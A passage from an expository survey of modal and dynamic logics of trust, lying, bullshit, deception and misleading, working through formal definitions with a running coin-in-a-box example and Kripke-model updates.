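Liau's operator does not specify what b trusts about a. From 1998 onwards, the logician Robert Demolombe divided trust into beliefs about particular qualities of the speaker. Each is a belief that an implication holds between two of the following: j tells i that φ, j believes φ, and φ is true. Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, define all six possible combinations. In Liau's notation they are:

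| i trusts j's | i believes that | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | if j tells i that φ, then j believes φ | B_i(I_ij φ → B_j φ) |
| Competence | if j believes φ, then φ is true | B_i(B_j φ → φ) |
| Validity | if j tells i that φ, then φ is true | B_i(I_ij φ → φ) |
| Cooperativity | if j believes φ, then j tells i that φ | B_i(B_j φ → I_ij φ) |
| Vigilance | if φ is true, then j believes φ | B_i(φ → B_j φ) |
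| Completeness | if φ is true, then j tells i that φ | B_i(φ → I_ij φ) |

Cooperativity, vigilance and completeness make it possible to learn from silence. Suppose a guard has the job of warning residents when the lift breaks down. Residents who trust the guard's completeness conclude that the lift is working if they hear no warning. They are wrong if the guard has not noticed the fault, which is a failure of vigilance, or has noticed it and kept quiet, which is a failure of cooperativity and may also be deception.

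Trust in sincerity and trust in competence together give a listener enough reason to believe a statement. Suppose a tells b "heads", and b trusts both a's sincerity and a's competence on this point:

1. Agent b notices the statement: B_b I_ba heads.
2. Because b trusts a's sincerity, B_b(I_ba heads → B_a heads).
3. From 1 and 2, by axiom K, b believes that a believes heads: B_b B_a heads.
4. Because b trusts a's competence, B_b(B_a heads → heads).
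5. From 3 and 4, again by axiom K, b believes heads: B_b heads.

Step 1 assumes that a listener always knows what a speaker has or has not said. Demolombe (2016) calls this assumption perfect communication in *Reasoning about Trust and Aboutness in the Context of Communication*.

Now suppose the coin is tails up. If a has seen this and says "heads", a is lying. The implication in step 2 is false, because a has said "heads" without believing it. Agent b therefore wrongly concludes that a believes heads (step 3) and that the coin is heads up (step 5). The implication in step 4 is true, but only because a does not believe heads.

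If a has misread the coin and honestly says "heads", the implication in step 2 is true and b is right in step 3 about what a believes. The implication in step 4 is false, because a believes the coin is heads up when it is tails up. In both cases b reasons correctly from a false premise. Since each premise is one of b's beliefs, b can make the same derivation whether a is lying or honest.

Sartre's prisoner shows why validity is a separate property. He said something true that he believed was false, which makes the implication for validity true and the one for sincerity false. A listener can also trust a speaker's validity without trusting the speaker's sincerity and competence. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a patient who thinks the doctor is merely passing on a diagnosis by a reliable assistant. The patient believes the diagnosis but does not have to believe that the doctor does.

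The definitions have a weakness, because "if … then" in logic is true whenever the first part is false. If b is certain that a will not say "heads", b automatically trusts a's sincerity on heads, even if b thinks a lies habitually. Similarly, if b already believes heads, b trusts everybody's validity on heads. The graded version by Amgoud and Demolombe comes closer to the everyday idea of a truthful person. It measures how firmly the listener holds the belief and how regularly, in the listener's view, one fact goes with the other.

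### Trust that implies honesty

Liau's central axiom does not require the listener to think that the speaker is sincere or competent. In Liau's stronger version, cautious trust, anyone who trusts j on φ believes that j says φ only if j believes it (sincerity), and that j believes φ only if it is true (competence). *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) shows that even cautious trust does not guarantee that the listener believes the speaker is honest.

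In the coin version of their counterexample, b believes that the coin lies tails up, that a believes this too, and that a has said so. The set of heads-worlds is still on b's list for a, so b trusts a on heads while believing that a thinks heads is false. The conditions for cautious trust hold because, as far as b can tell, a has neither said nor believed that the coin lies heads up.

The objection to cautious trust applies only before a says "heads". Afterwards, b believes that a believes heads, by steps 1 to 3 of the derivation. With Liau's basic form of trust, the problem remains after the statement, because b can believe heads on a's word while also believing that a thinks the coin lies tails up.

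Pearce and Uridia leave out the information operator and propose two logics in which trust directly implies a belief about the speaker:

- **L1:** T_ij φ → B_i ¬B_j ¬φ. If i trusts j on φ, then i believes that j does not believe the opposite.
- **L2:** T_ij φ → B_i B_j φ. If i trusts j on φ, then i believes that j believes φ.

In L1, if b trusts a on heads, b cannot think a would be lying by saying "heads", but can still think a would be bluffing. In L2, b can think neither. In the logic of belief that Pearce and Uridia prefer, agents may have inconsistent beliefs, so neither axiom follows from the other. If beliefs must be consistent, the L2 axiom implies the L1 axiom.

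Neither logic requires i to consider j competent. A buyer at a flea market may accept that a trader believes an appliance works, but still refuse to buy it after finding signs of damage.

*A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2018) uses the same link as L2 but gives trust its own arrows. It adds an axiom that i cannot trust j's sincerity on both φ and ¬φ. Suppose a says "heads" and a third agent, c, says "tails". In this logic, b can trust the sincerity of both, because honest people can disagree. In Liau's logic b cannot trust both, because b would then believe a contradiction. Liau's logic does allow b to trust a on both heads and tails, as symmetric trust requires, but Leturc and Bonnet's axiom rules this out.

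Because Leturc and Bonnet use arrows, their trust is closed under consequence, which Liau avoided. They defend this by arguing that it is reasonable to expect artificial agents to draw the consequences of what they accept. This is convincing for their own kind of trust, which concerns what the speaker has already said. If a has sincerely said "heads", then a also believes "heads, or the favourite will win". Liau's trust includes statements that a might make later, and for those the horse race example is still a good objection. Leturc and Bonnet have no information operator either, so the difference is only in how they interpret the trust operator. As in any logic with arrows, every agent trusts every other agent on all logical truths, whether or not anyone has stated them.

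Trust in sincerity does not pass from one person to the next. Suppose i trusts j's sincerity when j says, "I trust k's sincerity on φ." Then i believes that j believes that k believes φ, but i need not trust k, because j may be honest but wrong about k. Under Liau's optional transferability axiom, however, if i believes that j trusts k on φ, then i trusts k on φ.

### Trusting somebody to act

A different tradition begins with the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, for whom trust means relying on another agent to help achieve a goal. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2010), in *A logic of trust and reputation*, express their definition in a logic of time, action, belief and choice. Agent i trusts j to bring about φ by doing α if:

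- i has the goal φ;
- i believes that j is able to do α;
- i believes that j will achieve φ by doing α;
- i believes that j intends to do α.

This describes trust in a particular action here and now, which Herzig and colleagues call occurrent trust. They distinguish it from dispositional trust, which concerns what j would do in certain circumstances.

Because the definition includes goals, it can describe a patient who trusts a doctor to treat a disease but not to tell the truth about how serious it is. The logics of information cannot express this distinction. However, the definition is awkward when the action is a statement. Leturc and Bonnet point out that if α is telling i that ψ, the natural result φ is that i believes ψ. The definition then requires i to have the goal of believing ψ, but few patients want to believe that they are ill. Finding out whether ψ is true would be a better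 goal, but then i must believe that j's answer will be correct, which is again trust in validity.

*A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) also links trust to action. L-DINF is an epistemic logic for agents that work in groups with limited resources. In the extension, an evaluator assigns each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high, and a policy authority sets thresholds for each action. An agent may act alone if its level is at or above the autonomy threshold, may not act at all if it is at or below the blocking threshold, and must delegate if it is in between.

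In their example, a computer may have been broken into, and a junior analyst with medium trust wants to disconnect it from the network. Medium trust is enough to form this intention and to count as able to carry it out, but acting alone requires very high trust. The analyst therefore delegates to a senior colleague with very high trust, who chooses to restrict the machine's network access because this is less disruptive. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the analyst could no longer take part.

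Herzig and colleagues treat the belief that j intends to act as one of the conditions for trusting j. In the extended L-DINF, trust is instead a condition for the intention itself. An agent intends an action exactly when it can perform the action and its trust level is high enough. This is workable as a rule for which plans a system should allow, but it doesn't describe how a mind forms intentions. If the policy required a higher trust level for sabotaging the network than an employee had, that employee could not intend to sabotage it, even though an employee with very low trust is an obvious security concern.

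The trust levels also do not affect what agents believe. In the example, a sensor detects an alert and infers that an intruder has compromised the computer. No threshold applies to either step, so a highly trusted responder could act on a false alarm. Costantini and Pitoni leave for future work how trust affects accepting information and revising beliefs.

### Beliefs before and after a statement

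Liau's logic applies trust to information, but it describes only a single moment. Suppose b is undecided about the coin, with belief arrows from both worlds to both worlds, and trusts a on heads. Agent a now says "heads". We can record this by drawing b's information arrows for a from both worlds to h, so that b believes that a has said "heads". Liau's central axiom then requires all of b's belief arrows to lead to h, but two of them still lead to t, so the result is not a model of the logic. Something must change, but Liau's logic has no operation that deletes the two arrows, whereas the update for believed announcements deletes such arrows.

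What should happen is even less clear if b believed tails before a spoke. Agent b cannot keep believing tails while also trusting a on heads and believing that a said "heads", because b would then believe a contradiction. Liau's axioms allow b to give up the belief about the coin, stop trusting a on heads or decide that a said something else.

Amgoud and Demolombe handle such conflicts with a system that builds arguments for believing a statement and for trusting its source, works out which arguments attack each other, and selects sets of arguments that are acceptable together. In the graded version, stronger arguments can take priority. The system lets b choose between conflicting conclusions, but it does not produce an updated Kripke model of what b and the other agents believe about one another after the statement.

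## Defining lies, bullshit and deception by belief and intention (from 2010)

Logics of trust describe what a listener does with a statement. The traditional definition of lying also involves the speaker's intention, for which Liau's language has no operator. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, added one and used it to separate offensive lies from defensive ones. Their longer *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014) defines other kinds of dishonesty in the same way. Its logic, BIC, adds two operators to belief:

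- I_a φ: agent a intends φ. (Liau's I_ij, with two subscripts, stands for information received.)
- C_ab φ: agent a communicates φ to agent b.

Belief obeys KD45. Intention and communication satisfy axiom D, so nobody can intend or communicate a contradiction. Further axioms make agents aware of what they intend and communicate, and make every communication intentional. Silence is intentional too. If a does not tell b something, a intends not to tell b, so the logic cannot represent an agent who simply forgets to mention it. As in any logic based on accessibility relations, all three operators are closed under logical consequence.

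### Lying about the coin and lying about one's beliefs

Sakama and colleagues define lying in two ways, both of which they take from the philosopher James Mahon:

- **Lie about truth:** LIE_ab σ = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ. Agent a tells b that σ, believes that σ is false, and intends b to believe σ.
- **Lie about truthfulness:** LIE^B_ab σ = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ. Agent a tells b that σ, believes that σ is false, and intends b to believe that a believes σ.

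If a has seen tails and says "heads" to fool b, a normally has both intentions: that b believe the coin shows heads, and that b believe a thinks so. In Mahon's example, the liar has only the second. A crime boss tells one of his men, whom he has discovered to be an undercover FBI agent, that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot expect the agent to believe that, but he can hope the agent will think the boss believes it. Similarly, suppose b has secretly looked into the box and a has noticed. If a then says "heads" to pass for somebody who has misread the coin, a is lying about truthfulness but not about truth.

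The reverse can happen too, as in a share swindle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In a coin version, b distrusts a but trusts a's accomplice, who tells b that the coin is heads up and that a wrongly believes it is tails. Then a says "heads", wanting b to conclude that a tried to lie but told the truth by mistake. So a intends b to believe heads, but not to believe that a believes it. Mahon's broader definition counts a statement as a lie if it meets either formula. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) formalised and compared all twelve definitions that Mahon had studied.

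In the crime boss example, it is reasonable to assume that the boss does not intend the agent to believe that there are no informants. BIC does not imply this, however, because it has no axiom against intending something that one believes will not happen.

### What a liar can and cannot say

Many of the theorems in BIC identify impossible lies. Nobody can lie with a tautology, because the speaker would have to believe it false. Nobody can lie with a contradiction either, because nobody can communicate one. If a lies to b about the coin and sincerely tells b that it is raining, intending b to believe both, then "It is heads, and it is raining" is a lie as a whole. But a conjunction can be a lie without each part being one. For example, a job applicant who claims to be good at typing and technical writing may be lying only about the writing.

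A sentence such as "It is heads, and I don't believe it" cannot be a lie about truthfulness:

1. Agent a would have to intend b to believe that a believes the whole sentence.
2. If a believes heads, then by axiom 4 a believes that a believes heads. Agent a therefore cannot also believe the second half of the sentence.
3. Agent b reasons by the same logic, so b cannot believe that a believes the sentence. Agent a would be intending something impossible, which axiom D excludes.

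The sentence can still be a lie about truth. In that case a wants b to believe that the coin is heads up and that a does not believe it.

Liars always believe they are lying, because they have access to their own beliefs, intentions and statements. They can still lie to themselves, because BIC allows an agent who believes tails to intend to believe heads. Sakama and colleagues exclude this with an extra assumption, rational balance, under which nobody who believes something intends to stop believing it.

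### Bullshit, silence and half-truths

The same three operators define several other dishonest acts:

| Act | Definition | Example with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Lie with an objective φ | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) | a has bet on heads and seen tails, and says "heads" so that b will believe a has won |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ | b has not looked, and tells a newcomer "heads" |
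| Intentional bullshit | bullshit, with I_a B_b σ | b has not looked, and wants the newcomer to believe "heads" |
| Withholding information | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ | a has seen tails, and keeps quiet so that b will not believe it |
| Half-truth | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ | a says truthfully "It was heads this morning", but has since turned the coin over |

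(In the bullshit examples, b is the speaker and so takes the place of a in the formula.)

"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. Their formula is the belief condition for a bluff, but lacking a belief about whether a statement is true is different from not caring whether it is. The formula includes a witness who tries hard to remember and then guesses, and excludes a politician who would say anything to please a crowd but happens to believe this particular statement.

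If a speaker intends the listener to believe a statement, the statement is either sincere, a lie about truth or intentional bullshit, and only one of these. Agents cannot bullshit about their own beliefs, because axioms 4 and 5 ensure that an agent always believes either that it holds a given belief or that it does not. Two bullshit statements can together form a lie. Suppose two closed boxes each contain a coin, and b knows only that at least one coin shows tails. If b tells a newcomer that the first coin is heads and that the second is too, each statement is bullshit. But b believes that they are not both true, so if b intends the newcomer to believe both, their conjunction is a lie.

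Withholding information is not always wrong. Someone who does not tell a robber where the valuables are withholds information, as does a job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record. Every lie about truth also withholds the opposite of what is said. When a lies by saying "heads", a withholds "tails". Half-truths also withhold information. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping that she will marry him because she expects him to have a stable income. He does not mention that the company is nearly bankrupt.

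The definition of a half-truth has a technical weakness. It expresses "σ would lead b to believe δ" as b's belief in the plain conditional σ → δ. Sakama and colleagues remark that adding a further truth to a half-truth may spoil it, which matches how people behave. If a says, "It was heads this morning, and I have turned it over since", b will hardly conclude that the coin is heads now. But anyone who believes "if σ, then δ" also believes "if σ and anything else, then δ", so under the formula the longer statement is still a half-truth.

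They also write that a speaker can tell a half-truth with a tautology, but their formula rules this out. If σ is a tautology, believing σ → δ amounts to believing δ, so the formula would require a to both believe and not believe that b already believes δ. A conditional about what b would believe after hearing σ would avoid both problems, but BIC can't express it because it describes only a single moment.

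The conditional also causes a problem for lies with an objective. For example, a woman tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She wants the salesperson to believe that she can't talk, and may not care whether the salesperson believes that she is cooking. The definition therefore does not require her to intend that the salesperson believe what she says. But "if she is cooking, she can't talk" leads the salesperson to the desired conclusion only if the salesperson believes that she is cooking.

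Many liars want the hearer to do something as well as believe something. Sakama and colleagues describe a seller who praises a poor product so that the customer will buy it, but they have to express this goal as the customer's belief in "buy". *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* adds operators for desire and agency, so it can describe someone who changes another person's choices by changing that person's beliefs.

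### Maxims for dishonest speakers

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed maxims for cooperative conversation, among them not to say what one believes false or lacks evidence for, and to give as much information as the conversation requires. Lies and bullshit break the rules about truth and evidence, while withholding and half-truths break the rule about information. Sakama and colleagues offer six maxims for speakers who are going to be dishonest anyway:

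1. Lie as little as possible to achieve your objective.
2. Bullshit as little as possible to achieve it.
3. Withhold as little information as possible to achieve it.
4. Never lie if bullshit would achieve it.
5. Never lie or bullshit if withholding information would achieve it.
6. Never lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth would achieve it.

If "heads" is enough to win the bet, for example, agent a should not add "and I checked twice". The moral reason is that a bigger lie takes the listener further from reality. The selfish reasons are that it gives more chances of detection and restricts what the liar can say afterwards. Since a half-truth also withholds something, the last maxim makes sense only as a preference for half-truths over silence.

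If agents followed these maxims, a listener who caught one being dishonest could infer which other forms of dishonesty to expect from it. A known liar would presumably use the milder forms too, while a lawyer who mentions only the facts that favour a client may still refuse to lie. However, a listener cannot be sure that agents follow the maxims. The ranking also ignores consequences, since John's half-truth could harm Mary more than many lies would.

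### When the act must cause the belief

None of these definitions depends on what b ends up believing. Deception does, so a formula for it must include the listener's belief.

Under an earlier definition by Barry O'Neill, a deceives b about σ if a believes σ is false, intends b to believe σ, and b does believe σ. Sakama and colleagues object that this definition does not require a to do anything. Suppose b misreads the coin through a crack in the box and believes it shows heads. Agent a believes it shows tails and intends b to believe heads, but says nothing. This meets O'Neill's definition, although a did not cause b's mistake. Requiring a to have said "heads" would not be enough, because b might have ignored the remark and relied on the glimpse.

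Sakama and colleagues therefore add a causal operator. The formula φ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is a consequence of φ, and it implies that both are true. Each way of deceiving now has its own definition:

- **By lying:** LIE_ab σ ⇒ B_b σ
- **By bullshit:** intentional bullshit by a to b on σ ⇒ B_b σ
- **By withholding information:** a withholds σ from b ⇒ B_b ¬σ
- **By a half-truth:** a's half-truth σ, aimed at δ, ⇒ B_b δ

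An agent can also deceive by silence. Suppose a has promised to speak up if the coin landed tails. Agent a sees tails and says nothing, so b concludes that it landed heads. Without the promise, b might have stayed undecided, in which case a would have withheld the truth without causing a false belief.

Chisholm and Feehan would call that deception as well. They count four results: b gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief or fails to gain one. The deceiver may cause each result or allow it, which makes eight kinds of deception. Sakama and Caminada formalised all eight in a separate paper, using a logic of action.

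Much depends on how one interprets the causal operator, which Sakama and colleagues explain only briefly. They say that φ ⇒ ψ holds if ψ is true in all the relevant worlds where φ is true. This clause alone does not exclude the case of the crack in the box, because b may believe heads in every relevant world where a lies, even if the lie has no influence. To exclude it, one must also look at worlds where a does not lie. Chisholm and Feehan do this for beliefs that continue, asking whether the victim would have given up the belief if the deceiver had not acted.

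Sakama later returned to causation in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts*, which encodes how statements, beliefs and facts affect one another and translates this encoding into executable logic programs. It classifies a statement separately by whether it is true and whether the speaker believes it, so an honest mistake and a lie that happens to be true fall into different classes. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, uses causal models of games to define deception for agents that learn.

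Causing a false belief on purpose may still not count as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who uses a drug or brain surgery to make another person believe there are vampires in England. Many philosophers would not call this deception, because the victim's belief is not based on evidence. The four formulas exclude this case because in each of them a statement or a silence causes the belief.

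### Eighty-one ways to mislead

Ismail and Attia's *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion* defines misleading from the listener's point of view. A listener judges an event to be misleading if a source conveys P, P together with what everyone takes for granted would normally suggest Q, and Q is false or the source does not believe it. If a student claims to have worked all night, a professor who saw the student at a party can judge the claim misleading even without believing it. The source does not have to be a person, so a faulty sensor can mislead too.

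They then distinguish cases along four dimensions with three values each:

| Dimension | 0 | ? | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to harm the listener | intends not to harm | neither | intends to harm |
| Intention to deceive the listener | intends not to deceive | neither | intends to deceive |
| Source's belief about P | believes P | no belief either way | believes P is false |
| Effect on the listener of believing Q | good | neutral | bad |

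This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 variants, which Ismail and Attia number from M0 to M80 by how much each should damage the listener's trust. In M80, Steve wants to hurt his colleague Ashley's career, so he tells her there is no meeting when he knows there is one. Her employer then penalises her for missing it. If she instead uses the time for work that earns her a raise, the case is M78.

The table lists the dimensions from most to least important, and a higher value on one outweighs everything below it. Ismail and Attia support this order with experiments in which selfishness and a willingness to harm damaged trust more than deception itself. But the strict ranking has odd results. For example, it rates someone who means harm but has no wish to deceive, believes what they say and ends up helping the listener (M54) as worse than a liar who does damage but is indifferent to harm (M53).

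The middle value also covers sources that have no mind. If a faulty camera shows heads to b, who then loses a bet, this is variant M41, as is a careless rumour from somebody who doesn't know whether it is true. Ismail and Attia plan to test their analysis with experiments on people. They also conclude that a logic of misleading needs desire and causation as well as belief and intention, because harm is an effect that the victim does not want.

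### Cases that the definitions handle badly

In Carson's example, a student denies cheating to a dean who knows the truth. The denial meets neither definition of lying, because the student does not intend the dean to believe it or to think it sincere. It is not bullshit, because the student has a belief on the matter, and it is not withholding, because the student does not mind the dean knowing. BIC therefore has no category for this denial, although many people would call it a lie.

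The formula for deception by lying counts Sartre's prisoner as deceiving his interrogators, even though his lie made them believe, correctly, that his comrade was in the cemetery. This is because the formula requires only that the speaker believes σ is false. Adding ¬σ to the formula would correct this. But Augustine, in a passage that van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote, observes that such a speaker still deceives in one respect, because the listeners are wrong about what the speaker thinks.

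Another difficulty is that a speaker can use the truth to deceive a listener who expects a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a joke in which Pavel, on a train from Moscow, tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel must want him to think that he is going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. Similarly, if b expects a to lie, a can look at the coin, see tails and say "tails" to make b believe heads. In BIC, this counts as sincere communication, because a believes what a says. It is not a half-truth, since a does not want b to believe "tails". None of the four formulas for deception applies, even if b is deceived. The same is true of Augustine's ill-wisher, who sends a distrustful traveller to the robbers by truthfully warning against them.

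### Leaving intention out

Dropping intention removes much of this complexity. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch requires only that the speaker believe the statement is false. He compares this with the theory of belief revision, which describes how someone takes in new information but not what made it acceptable. He also rejects the stronger condition that the speaker must think the listener could believe the lie, because a speaker who doesn't know whether the listener could believe it can still be lying. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues leave out the decision to accept information, calling this "a useful abstraction" that lets them concentrate on how beliefs change.

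If the definition of lying leaves out intention, Carson's student counts as a liar, as Carson thinks he should, but so does an actor who speaks a false line on stage. The speaker's intention therefore matters for defining lying. It matters less for working out what b believes after a statement, because a credulous listener reacts in the same way whatever the speaker wanted. Sakama and colleagues do not describe that reaction, and say that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit it better.

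Van Ditmarsch nevertheless finds it strange that they do not treat lying as an operation that changes beliefs. His objection concerns statements about the listener's own beliefs. Suppose b is undecided, and a, who has seen tails, says, "It is heads, and you don't believe it." To lie about truth in BIC, a must intend b to believe the whole sentence. An agent with KD45 beliefs cannot believe this about itself, so the lie is impossible in BIC. Yet a can easily tell it, and van Ditmarsch would call it successful if b comes to believe heads. Agent b did not believe heads before a spoke but does afterwards, and a logic that describes a single moment cannot represent both states.

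## Lies between agents, and how different listeners take them (2011 to 2014)

Van Ditmarsch's own logic treats a lie as an operation that changes a Kripke model. He set it out in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* and published a revised version in 2014 as *Dynamics of Lying*. The speaker is now one of the modelled agents instead of an outside observer. Listeners who hear something they already believe to be false can accept it and end up with inconsistent beliefs, reject it, or accept it and give up whatever conflicts with it.

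An outside announcer can represent a sincere speaker a by truthfully announcing "a believes heads", but cannot represent a lying one. Falsely announcing "a believes heads" would delete a's only arrow from t, just as announcing "heads" does.

### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

When a says φ to b, the event model has three events, which differ only in what a believes:

| Event | Written | Precondition | What a thinks is happening | What b thinks is happening |
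|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | !_a φ | B_a φ | truthful | truthful |
| Lying | ¡_a φ | B_a ¬φ | lying | truthful |
| Bluffing | ¡!_a φ | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | bluffing | truthful |

A speaker with consistent beliefs satisfies exactly one of the preconditions. "Truthful" means sincere, so someone who misreads the coin and reports what they believe makes a truthful announcement that is false.

Agent a can bluff in the coin example only if the listener, b, is unsure whether a has looked into the box. The model therefore needs four worlds: t and h, where a has looked, and t′ and h′, where a has not. Since a cannot tell t′ and h′ apart, a's arrows lead from each of them to both. Agent b's arrows lead from every world to all four.

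Agent a now says "heads". Four worlds and three events give twelve pairs, but only four remain because each world satisfies only one event's precondition. Agent a recognises the event, so a's arrows stay the same. Agent b's arrows must lead to a truthful event, and only h satisfies the precondition for one, so they all now lead to (h, truthful).

| Actual world | a believes | b believes | b believes that a believes |
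|---|---|---|---|
| (h, truthful) | heads | heads | heads |
| (t, lying) | tails | heads | heads |
| (t′, bluffing) | neither | heads | heads |
| (h′, bluffing) | neither | heads | heads |

In every case b also thinks that heads is now common belief between them, and a is aware of what b thinks. In the last row, b is right about the coin by luck but wrong about a.

The axioms for belief follow the same pattern:

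- **Truthful:** [!_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a φ → B_b [!_a φ]ψ), and [!_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a φ → B_a [!_a φ]ψ)
- **Lying:** [¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [!_a φ]ψ), and [¡_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a [¡_a φ]ψ)
- **Bluffing:** [¡!_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) → B_b [!_a φ]ψ), and [¡!_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) → B_a [¡!_a φ]ψ)

The listener's axioms all have the truthful announcement inside the belief, as in the outside-observer logic, while the speaker's axioms have whichever announcement a is really making.

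These axioms show when a lie about the coin succeeds. If a believes tails, "after the lie, b believes heads" reduces to B_b [!_a heads]heads. The announcement does not move the coin, so [!_a heads]heads amounts to B_a heads → heads. The lie therefore succeeds exactly when

B_b(B_a heads → heads)

is true beforehand. This is Demolombe's formula for trust in a's competence. The other half of trust, the belief that a is sincere, comes from the event model, where b's arrows lead only to the truthful event. In the four-world example, a is never wrong about the coin, so b trusts a's competence. With a fifth world, in which the coin lies tails up and a has misread it as heads, b would come to believe that a believes heads but would stay undecided about the coin. So even a "credulous" listener need not believe every fact it hears. It only takes every speaker to be honest.

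Van Ditmarsch suggests that the strongest useful condition for a successful lie may be that a believes φ is false, b considers φ possible, and it is common belief that a has an opinion about φ and b has none. The original story, in which everybody knows that only a has looked, meets this condition for the lie "heads".

Credulous listeners can still end up with inconsistent beliefs, as they can with believed announcements. When the model includes the speaker a, this happens to a listener b exactly when b was already certain that a did not believe φ, because b then has no arrow to a world where a's statement is sincere.

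### Sceptical listeners

*A system for consistency preserving belief change* (Steiner, 2006) had already proposed a way to avoid this. An agent accepts a statement unless it already believes the opposite, in which case it ignores the statement. Van Ditmarsch calls such agents sceptical.

Steiner's announcements go to a chosen group, and everybody else notices nothing. The update makes two copies of each world, one in which the announcement has happened and one in which it has not. Outsiders have arrows only into the copy where nothing has happened. Members of the group have arrows within the other copy, and for them there are two axioms, depending on what member i believed before:

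- If i considered φ possible: [φ]B_i ψ ↔ B_i(φ → [φ]ψ)
- If i believed ¬φ: [φ]B_i ψ ↔ B_i [φ]ψ

An agent who accepts φ loses its arrows to worlds where φ is false. It keeps at least one arrow, because it considered φ possible and so had an arrow to a world where φ is true. An agent who rejects φ keeps all its arrows, so axiom D holds in both cases. Axioms 4 and 5 also hold, because an introspective agent makes the same choice at every world it considers possible. A KD45 model therefore remains a KD45 model after any announcement.

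Steiner's example is a game played with three cards, an Ace and two Queens. Each of the three players holds one card and sees only that card. Player 1 has the Ace and secretly tells player 2, "I do not have the Ace." Player 2 accepts this and concludes that player 3 has it. Player 1 also belongs to the group that receives the statement, but he rejects it because he can see his own card. Player 3 does not suspect that anything was said.

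Treating the speaker as one more sceptical listener works for liars, who disbelieve what they say, but not for bluffers. If a tells b "heads" without having looked into the box, a considers heads possible and so, by Steiner's rule, starts to believe it. Leaving a out of the group also fails, because a would then not notice having spoken.

The rule also favours whoever speaks first. If an undecided b hears the lie "heads" and then the truth "tails", b keeps believing heads. Steiner accepts that this can happen to agents who do not know whether their source is reliable, and proves that no announcement can make an agent give up a belief about plain facts. An announcement can, however, make an agent give up a belief about beliefs. For example, an undecided b believes "I do not believe heads", and drops this belief on accepting heads.

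Van Ditmarsch turns the rule into an event model. For an outside speaker and a single listener b, it has three events:

| Event | Precondition | What b thinks is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted truth | φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | accepted truth |
| Accepted lie | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | accepted truth |
| Rejected statement | B_b ¬φ | rejected statement |

The extra condition ¬B_b ¬φ means that b finds the statement believable. If b does not, b's beliefs stay the same whether or not the statement is true.

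This last point no longer holds when there are two listeners, b and c. The statement φ can be true or false, and each listener can accept or reject it, which gives eight combinations. Van Ditmarsch merges the two in which both listeners reject φ, because neither listener can tell them apart, and is left with seven events. Agent b knows its own reaction but often cannot tell whether c accepts the statement. In the coin example, b has secretly seen tails and thinks that c is undecided. When a voice calls "heads", b rejects it but now believes that c believes heads.

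Speakers face the same uncertainty about their listeners. Van Ditmarsch retells Steiner's parable of a person who receives unwelcome news by telephone, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up. This response is supposed to make it common knowledge that the message arrived but was not accepted. Van Ditmarsch objects that the caller cannot distinguish this case from one in which the listener would have accepted the message. A speaker in the model may not know what the listener believes, even though an outside observer does.

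He therefore combines truthful, lying and bluffing announcements with acceptance or rejection by b, which gives six events. Agent a knows which kind of announcement it is making, but cannot tell from the event whether b accepts it. If b rejects the announcement, b considers all three kinds possible, but b's beliefs about a can rule some out. If b has secretly seen tails and believes that a has looked too, only lying fits, so b detects the lie. If b is unsure whether a has looked, b concludes that a is either lying or bluffing.

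In the 2011 version, b accepts φ if b considers φ possible. That condition is not enough here if b is undecided about the coin but certain that a has not looked. Agent b then accepts a's "heads" because heads is possible, but b considers no world possible in which a believes heads, so b's beliefs become inconsistent. To prevent this, acceptance must require that b considers it possible that a believes φ (¬B_b ¬B_a φ). With this condition, a listener who has seen tails but thinks that a may have misread the coin comes to believe that a is honestly mistaken. Van Ditmarsch describes the same charitable reaction.

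### Lies about numbers

Van Ditmarsch's extended example is a riddle in which the statements concern the players' own knowledge. Anne and Bill each have a natural number whispered to them, and both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4.

Anne lies and says, "I know your number." She could know it only if she had 0, since Bill would then have to have 1. Bill has 3, so he knows that her claim is false. A credulous Bill would end up believing everything, including contradictions, while a sceptical Bill would reject the claim. Anne could not foresee that Bill would recognise the lie, because he might have had 1. He would then have thought that she had 0 or 2, believed her, and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

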